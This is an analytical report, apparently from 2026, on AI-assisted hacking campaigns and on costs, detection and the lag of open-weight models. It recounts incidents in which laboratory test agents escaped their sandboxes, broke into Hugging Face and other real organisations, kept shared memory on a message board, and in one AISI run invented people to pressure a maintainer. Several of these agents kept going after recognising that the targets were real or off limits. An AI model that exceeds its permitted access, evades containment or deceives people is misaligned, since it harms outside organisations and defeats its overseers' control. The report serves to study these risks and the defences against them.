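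Most attackers in these cases did not need the strongest model available. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI mostly found DeepSeek's Flash models on the ARTEX installations it examined. The Cairn operator also appears to have used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, inside Claude Code. A mention of Claude Code in a report therefore doesn't always show which model did the reasoning.

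The FBI attributed the popularity of the Flash models to their balance of capabilities, low cost and lack of observable safeguards against such requests. Attackers may have accepted a weaker model because it was cheap or refused fewer requests. According to Graham, GTG-1002 chose Claude in 2025 because American models were the best. A year later, Vapor Panda ran mostly on a Chinese model, so a model good enough for its purposes was evidently available outside the United States.

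Such a model may be good enough because breaking into a neglected website takes far fewer steps than crossing a corporate network. Another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, did poorly at the latter in AISI's tests.

The targets were often weak as well. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. Incident responders at Arete say in *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* that attackers using ARTEX still look for exposed interfaces, guest accounts with too many permissions and weak login systems. Kumari says in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the frameworks GTIG examined can find relatively simple flaws.

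However, "known flaws" can mean either specific disclosed flaws or familiar types of flaw, and the two require different amounts of reasoning. The PaperCut attacker used specific flaws that the vendor had disclosed days before. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* describes how the Cairn agents looked for familiar types of flaw but had to find them on individual companies' sites. At one large company, they found nothing in the main application, so they searched records for related systems, located a control panel and spent hours working out a subtle weakness in how it handled data. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience, said such solutions were not straightforward. Unless the agents' report was wrong, an inexpensive model evidently found one at least once.

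Cheap models also suit attackers who have many interchangeable targets. The Cairn operator paid about $4 per site and $50 per break-in. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a stronger model would have cost $50 per site and doubled the number of break-ins to 200. The campaign would have cost $60,000 instead of $5,000, so each of the extra 100 break-ins would have cost $550. The operator could get another 100 for $50 each by using the cheap model on 1,200 more shops, if enough similar shops remained.

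An attacker who wants one particular organisation can't make that trade. In the Greek case, Vapor Panda's operator used keys from old leaks to make up for whatever the model could not do. Without such keys, the operator might have needed a stronger model. The widespread use of DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that modest reasoning is enough against some weak targets, but it doesn't show how much attackers would gain from better reasoning against strong ones.

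The Cairn agents failed at 92% of sites. Some of those sites were probably secure against any available model, while others may have had flaws that V4.1 Flash missed. Fagerland found an average success rate of about 10% across the groups he studied, but the groups had different tasks, so comparing them can't separate the model's effect from the targets'. To see whether a stronger model would do better, a security team could rerun a sample of the failed attempts with one, with the site owners' permission.

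### Attackers who left the door open

Many of these cases came to light because the attackers were careless. CrowdStrike found the four attackers of May to August because they had left their frameworks in open directories. Exposed servers also revealed exploit_agent, the Cairn panels and much of the set-up used to attack the South Korean banks. Careful attackers are likely to be under-represented among the known cases, and they may use stronger models, better scaffolds or closer supervision.

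The bias is less severe for ARTEX because its deployments are easier to count. According to Shivam, the security company Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted the ARTEX dashboard. But researchers could read the databases of only ten, about 0.4%, and those ten were misconfigured. The count may also include legitimate testers, since ARTEX is a tool for authorised testing too.

Exposed servers can reveal failed attacks, which ordinary incident reports usually omit because they begin with a victim. Cairn's panels recorded failures as well as successes, so Fagerland could estimate a success rate. Without the panels, the campaign would have looked like a series of unrelated break-ins at online shops, if anyone had noticed the break-ins at all.

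Counts of detected attacks are harder to interpret. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Part of that increase may be real, since ARTEX was spreading quickly. But defenders had also learned to recognize it, and GTIG says the current frameworks leave traces that make them easier to catch. Attacks by agents that leave fewer traces might not be counted.

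Model developers see a different sample because they can inspect how customers use the models they provide. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 labels for separate groups or operations under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. But a developer can't see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private server, and exploit_agent was connected to such models as well as commercial ones.

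## What do break-ins by laboratories' own test agents show about network access?

In the criminal and state campaigns of 2026, someone told the agents whom to attack, even if only by naming a few countries and a type of business. Between April and July that year, agents also broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic were running these agents to measure how well their models could hack. AISI had a similar incident in July, although its agents' most serious attempts failed.

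All of these agents had capable models, long runs and ordinary tools. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on the lack of an internet connection to keep them away from outsiders. The incidents therefore give some idea of what happens when an agent that already has the model, loop and tools gains network access, though nobody designed them as an experiment.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to write a working exploit for a specific software flaw. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says the test environment was meant to offer tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, but no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents also ran without the products' usual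 instructions or the second model that can review risky actions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

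The agents got onto the internet by exploiting flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to their tests. They found login keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and combined these with flaws in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

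The agents that attacked online shops in the autumn left little evidence of what they could do after breaking in. The Hugging Face agents moved through the victim's network and took data without a person choosing any of the steps. But there were hundreds of these agents, and they ran on a stronger model than most criminals have used.

The agents also made an important reasoning mistake by basing much of the attack on an unsupported assumption. METR concluded that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI would score their work, because they expected a strict check on how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had not implemented that check. Unsupported assumptions were also common in the failed runs on the Canadian test network.

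Agents first got past the barrier around the tests in late May, through the package service, and in June they took administrator control of that service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI says it rebuilt the service and closed the known gaps on 5 and 6 July, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access on 8 July.

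### A message board as memory

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all leave traces in the package service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR found that by the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most 6% took part in these exchanges.

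The agents used the board as shared, persistent memory. The agent that started it later passed its notes to a newly arrived agent, which had the same task and a much larger token budget and continued the work. Some agents saved copies of their notes there because the test machines occasionally reset and wiped an agent's recent memory. Material that agents left in the package service lasted even longer. According to OpenAI, agents running a different model found some of it on 19 July and used it to regain administrator access.

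Agents also used the board to divide up the work. The newcomer handed out roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Agents agreed on rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly a discovery could spread among agents. According to METR, one agent found working login keys on 10 July and, the next morning, a way to read confidential data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it to the agents' shared board, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing. That afternoon, a third agent ran commands on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than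 90% joined in.

The board's effect on the result is harder to judge. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have reached, but there was no comparison group without a board. The agents also wasted effort on false theories and overruled one another. OpenAI's report attributes the main chain of steps inside Hugging Face to "an instance" of the research model, which could mean that one agent did much of the work, whereas METR credits different agents with different breakthroughs. If METR is right, the board probably mattered a great deal, because each agent could start from what the last one had found.

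METR's counts are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Those reading agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and the same model had taken part in the attack.

### Open by mistake

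OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments supplied by Irregular, the testing company. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products.

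In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

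Anthropic says Claude used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. This is good evidence that these agents already had enough skill to break into some real organisations and had lacked only network access, which they got without having to defeat any barrier.

Such break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the company doesn't say how many of the machines were actually online. The rate among those that were online could be much higher.

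### Open on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, because human attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm.

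The average was 8%, but the models differed greatly. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% is a rough figure, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI notes that these mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behavior, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

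### When network access is the constraint

For an agent with some other task to break into an outside organisation, it must have a route there, choose to attack and succeed:

P(break-in) = P(route) × P(attack, given a route) × P(success, given an attack)

A sealed test is meant to make the first factor zero. If it does, a better model, a longer run or better tools won't help an agent attack outside targets, so network access is the limiting factor almost by definition. Anthropic's incidents show that the other two factors can be above zero for agents using ordinary tools and basic techniques.

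This reasoning assumes that the agent can't create a route for itself, but OpenAI's agents did. They succeeded partly through skill at finding flaws and partly through persistence. OpenAI found that the chance of an agent joining the message board could rise with the difficulty of its task and how much it reasoned. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A better model or a longer run can also raise the chance of finding a way out, so network access is not fully independent of M and L, and a barrier that contains one generation of models may not contain a later one.

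Network access can also mean permission, set by rules about which systems an agent may touch. Such rules did little to stop the agents at OpenAI. Their instructions told them to use only one specific flaw in the target software, and many of them recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that limited what it did, but such concerns rarely changed the agents' behaviour.

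Better instructions might have prevented the incident. In preliminary experiments afterward, OpenAI found that its production scaffold and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The second factor in the formula can therefore be very small even when a route exists, which is evidence that limited access isn't the only thing keeping capable agents from attacking outsiders. But an attacker can replace the scaffold and instructions, so the finding is reassuring mainly about accidents.

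The test conditions were unusual in other ways. OpenAI gave some agents far more tokens for reasoning than its products allow, and many of the tasks may have been impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% were impossible. Models had produced correct answers to 78% of the tasks, so either that estimate is too high or some of the answers came from routes the creators had not intended. Agents with solvable tasks, normal token budgets and working safeguards would presumably look for a way out much less often.

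AISI's results are the strongest evidence against the idea that access is all a capable agent needs. Every agent had an open connection, yet 112 of the 122 runs included no unsanctioned action, and the most serious attempts failed. But these results mostly reflect what the agents tried to do, since their task was to solve a simulated network and nobody had asked them to attack real ones. They are little evidence of how often the agents would have succeeded if asked.

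Deliberate attackers, by contrast, already have an internet connection and instruct their agents to attack, so the first two factors are close to one and only the chance of success remains. They are more likely to lack access inside a particular network. Vapor Panda's operator supplied old keys to get in, and other attackers first broke in by hand. At Hugging Face, agents found keys themselves because users had left them in public. How much inside access limits an attack therefore depends partly on what the target and its users have exposed.

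OpenAI says it now bars high-risk tests from any direct or indirect internet connection and enforces this with two independent layers of controls. AISI will require a justification each time it grants internet access. These limits make accidents less likely, but they also make the tests less like real attacks. An agent that can't download a tool or look up a newly published flaw may fail a task that it could complete for a criminal who gives it internet access, so a test without that access could understate what attackers can do with the model.

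## What holds attacks back when model, loop and tools are all in place?

An attacker with a capable model, a long run and good tools can still fail because defenders notice the attack and stop it. The attacker may also lose access to the model, run out of money, or act on false results. S(M, L, T) doesn't show these limits separately, because it takes the target as fixed and assumes the attacker already has the model. Researchers have plenty of evidence on access and cost, where they can look up prices, but much less on active defence, which may matter more.

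### Networks with someone watching

AISI's first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, software that watches individual machines for signs of attack, and real-time incident response. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) had already described existing tests as poor at representing defensive monitoring. In July 2026, when AISI published its results for open-weight models, its ranges still had no defenders.

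Zero Energy had modern protections but no security team. Even GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to beat it, so the protections would at least have given a team time to react.

AISI also ran agents in a monitored test copy of its own systems, with the same detection and defences as the live version. All the models found weaknesses worth fixing, and AISI reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. AISI also uses more advanced monitoring, so this result mainly concerns organisations that rely on a basic product and could therefore miss an agent completely.

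A response team could greatly reduce the agent's chance of success in the 32-step example. With up to three tries per step, an agent that recognises all its failures completes the chain 77% of the time if nobody is watching. If one failed try in ten leads defenders to shut the attack down, the success rate drops to 38%, the same as for an agent that misses one failure in ten. If half of the failed tries end the attack, it drops to 2.2%. Defenders may notice successful steps too. A 2% chance of discovery at each of 32 steps would by itself end 48% of attacks.

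These figures hold only if defenders respond in time. The FBI reported that some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours, so a team that reads its alerts the next morning would often be too late.

The documented campaigns hit real networks, some of which presumably had good defences, but the reports don't separate failures caused by defenders from other failures. The best hint is that Vapor Panda's operator asked the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software, evidently expecting it to cause trouble. This account comes from CrowdStrike, which sells the software, but the request is at least specific.

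### Speed at the expense of stealth

GTIG found that attackers' current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", as Help Net Security reported in November. The frameworks generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable identifiers and traces in code, which help defenders detect an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google has deployed rules that detect ARTEX by its behaviour and volume of activity.

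Attackers can remove some of these traces more easily than others. An identifier comes from the scaffold, so a programmer can remove it without a better model. The volume of activity comes from the agent's speed, so attackers have to slow the agent down to reduce it. At the rates CrowdStrike gave for ARTEX and for a person typing commands, an agent working at human pace would need over 37 hours to do what it now does in one. A spy agency might accept that delay, but a criminal might not if they expect the target to install an update within days.

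Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, told the magazine that changes in activity can expose attackers even when they use legitimate tools and valid passwords. If she is right, an agent using an employee's stolen credentials can still be detected when it behaves differently from that employee.

The noise may not reflect a limit in the models. The operator who set agents on 1,200 online shops had little to lose if some owners noticed, and so little reason to be quiet. Attackers took more care in the credential-theft campaign that GTIG described in September. Their traffic came from a victim's own cloud systems, and so from legitimate addresses, Help Net Security reported.

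Irregular's tests are better evidence of a limit, because the agents were supposed to avoid detection and GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at it than its predecessor. GTIG's finding could also be partly due to careless attackers being overrepresented among the known cases. GTIG expects stealth to improve as the models and frameworks do.

### Getting and keeping a strong model

Cost seems to be a barrier mainly for attackers who want premium models on a large scale or need their own hardware. In September, GTIG called the cost of premium models and powerful computers "one of the primary barriers for threat actors seeking to operationalize AI", but each break-in in the Cairn campaign cost about $50 in tokens. The 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents read in one intrusion would have cost only about $1,200 at the rate AISI estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, and $17 at the rate for DeepSeek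 V4-Pro.

The trade in stolen access suggests that attackers want premium models. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. It also reports that there were many more buyers and sellers, and that demand centred on coding agents and commercial models such as Claude and Gemini. Some of the price increase may reflect higher subscription prices. The rest would mean that demand grew faster than supply, which would be odd if free models served attackers equally well.

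The thefts, known as LLMjacking, can be expensive for victims. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a reseller called Jet Night, which offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, compared with $100–250 for a similar legitimate plan. One of its suppliers used a victim's stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Other sellers offer discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

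Stolen access isn't always cheap, though. Some resellers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, so 100 million tokens would cost between $10 and $2,500. AISI estimated that a legitimate run of that size with Opus 4.6 would cost $85. The resale prices may cover different models or count tokens differently, but buyers paying near the top of the range probably want something other than a discount, such as anonymity or a model that refuses less.

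Providers try to keep attackers out by training models to refuse harmful requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts. SecurityBrief reports that Google disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets. In one of them, a China-linked group tried to design an attack framework with Gemini, but the framework never got past development.

Bans often interrupt attackers without stopping them for good. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims revoked their keys, but some sellers promise a free replacement for any account that a provider blocks. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that some China-linked groups pool accounts from several providers. Attackers can also do a lot before a ban. One botnet made millions of calls over about 24 hours before anyone revoked the credentials,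 and a typical successful break-in in the Cairn campaign took 23. Persistent memory also makes a ban less disruptive, because an attacker whose notes survive can continue with another account.

Refusals blocked some of Singer and colleagues' tests, but they didn't stop the four attackers that CrowdStrike studied between May and August. They may have a larger effect on which model attackers use. If attackers choose a weaker model, such as DeepSeek's Flash, to avoid refusals, the safeguards have reduced M without preventing the attack.

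Some criminals may not have tried very hard to get access. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists little incentive to change tactics as a barrier, along with restricted access and high cost. A gang that already makes money from phishing has no pressing need for an agent. Researchers told Axios that all three barriers were starting to fall.

### Four to seven months behind

Attackers who use open-weight models don't have to worry about bans, but these models are weaker than the leading closed ones. In July 2026, AISI compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and estimated that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

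| Open-weight model | Closest match on 70 narrow tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | As far as Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range for the lag doesn't quite fit DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it came out, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's real lag on long attacks must be more than seven months. AISI regards the results from its cyber ranges as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer cyber ranges than narrow tasks. It may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

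Other evaluations put GLM-5.2 at about the same level or higher. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, although that assessment covers much more than hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep found it comparable to leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. These are individual skills, and AISI also found the model relatively strong at them.

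The effect of a lag of a few months depends on how fast the best models improve. If their time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, they can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a model four to seven months behind can. That gap may make no difference in an attack on a neglected website, but it could matter a great deal on a network like Zero Energy, where one model failed and the next succeeded.

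AISI also warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, since GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had matched only older models. Results from Kimi K3 have since partly answered that question. It finished The Last Ones once in ten runs, compared with three for the first version of Mythos Preview. Its developer planned to release the weights at the end of July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

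Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that the debate over who should have access to the strongest models no longer matters. Uren reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious actors. Restrictions probably can't keep any given level of capability from attackers for more than about half a year, but they can still delay access to each new level, which gives defenders time to fix flaws.

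### Was a human expert cheaper?

Bowley argued in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert could complete The Last Ones more cheaply than Mythos Preview. AISI hadn't published the cost of the model's runs, so Bowley started from the best Opus 4.6 run, which cost about $80 for 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and Bowley assumed it needed more tokens for the harder steps at the end, which gave an estimate of about $880 per run. With three successes in ten runs, each success would cost $2,900–3,500. An expert who needed 14 hours, at British rates of $125–190 an hour, would cost $1,750–2,625.

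Two of these inputs, the $880 run cost and the 14 hours of expert time, look wrong. AISI capped every run at 100 million tokens, so at five times the price of an Opus run, a Mythos Preview run should have cost at most about $425. An $880 run would need more than 200 million tokens. AISI's post on the model estimates that an expert would need 20 hours.

| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
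|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Bowley's estimate | $880 | 30% | $2,900–3,500 |
| Mythos Preview, with the token cap | $425 | 30% | $1,400 |
| Newer checkpoint, same price | $425 | 60% | $710 |
| Expert, 14 hours | $1,750–2,625 | assumed 100% | $1,750–2,625 |
| Expert, 20 hours | $2,500–3,800 | assumed 100% | $2,500–3,800 |

With these corrections, the model was already cheaper than the expert in April 2026, and the newer checkpoint was cheaper still. AISI estimated how long an expert would take but not how often one would succeed, which favours the expert. The comparison also leaves out the person who sets up and supervises the runs, which favours the model. But at the same hourly rates, supervision would have to take 2.6 to 3.8 hours per run before the expert became cheaper than the first version of the model.

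Human experts compare even less favourably on cost in later figures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, enough to pay an expert for 53 to 81 minutes. It's hard to believe that anyone could take over that network so quickly. Cheaper models can also do easier work. AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28.

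Bowley's conclusion could still hold for a defended target. Cost per success assumes that an attacker can fail twice and try again under the same conditions. If the first failed attempt alerts the owner, who then closes the way in, the attacker gets only one run, with a 30% chance of success. In that case, an expert who usually succeeds the first time may be worth the higher price.

### Exploits that did not work

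On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Around 70% of websites use PHP, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Hundreds of supposed exploits then appeared online, but they didn't work. Language models had probably written them, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, which reports on GTIG's findings. Security researchers had to check them while also looking for real attacks.

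The attacks began at once, but with little success at first. Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the announcement and millions by early the next day, according to Cybernews' *PHP’s nightmare is far from over*. Two days after the announcement, security companies still hadn't confirmed a successful attack. Within five days of the fixes, a researcher's decoy servers had recorded one and a second expert had confirmed it, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*.

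These flaws were unusually hard to exploit, and an exploit also had to match the server's exact PHP version. By GTIG's reasoning, the case should otherwise have favoured language models, because the flaws had already been fixed. GTIG thinks models are especially good at attacking such flaws because the attacker can concentrate on a few sources, such as the old and new versions of the code.

A strong model could apparently still help with the PHP flaws. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) confirms that someone had demonstrated a working exploit. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), researchers at the security company Wiz said that building one had been at the edge of what people could do and that frontier models had made it substantially easier. Tom's Hardware credits GPT-5.6 Sol with discovering the flaws, although PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years.

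A strong model used by experts contributed to a success, while other people using other models produced hundreds of failures. The difference could come from the models, the people or the testing. Testing should have been easy, since anyone can install an old version of PHP on their own machine and see whether the exploit works. Many of those who posted exploits probably didn't bother, because being wrong in public had few consequences for them. The failures are therefore good evidence that models produce convincing exploits that don't work, but weak evidence that a serious attacker couldn't filter them out.

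Attackers who rely on an exploit have more reason to test it, but they make mistakes too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes criminals using AI to write an exploit for a flaw that the software's developer didn't know about. They planned to use it on a large scale, but errors in their implementation probably interfered. Google told the developer, who fixed the flaw. Like GTG-1002's fabricated credentials, the errors may have undone much of the benefit of using the model.

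### Would better reasoning remove these limits?

Better models have already overcome several of these limits. Zero Energy's protections stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not the next two OpenAI models, and the cost of a successful run there fell by 61% between those two. A model that reasons better should also be more likely to test its own exploits and to recognize when a noisy approach is a bad idea. On this view, staying stealthy, keeping costs down and checking their work are tasks that current models do badly and later models should do better.

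Access to models is different, because improving a model doesn't give attackers access to it. If a provider restricts a new model, the gap between the best existing model and the best one attackers can use can even widen. Access determines which model (M) an attacker has, just as money determines how large a loop (L) the attacker can afford, so it isn't a fourth capability alongside reasoning, loops and tools. For example, an attacker with a stolen Claude account has a better model until the account stops working.

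The target's defences are the strongest candidate for a separate constraint. An attack's chance of success depends on them as well as on the model, loop and tools. A better model raises that chance if the defences stay the same, as they do on a cyber range. On a real network, the defences can improve too, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, sometimes months before attackers get access to those models. Stealth may also be harder to learn than exploitation, because an agent gets little feedback on whether anyone has noticed it.

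A cyber range could test how far better reasoning can compensate for detection by defenders. Evaluators would run a weaker and a stronger model on the same network, with and without a response team. If the stronger model kept its lead with the team present, that would suggest models can learn to overcome detection. If both models mostly failed with the team present, better reasoning alone would not be enough, at least for those models.

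Many organisations will fail any such test. Tom's Hardware reports that when the October fixes came out, 73% of PHP installations online were running versions that PHP's developers no longer supported. Against such targets, an attacker may not need stealth or the best model, and D will stay low however good the available defences become.
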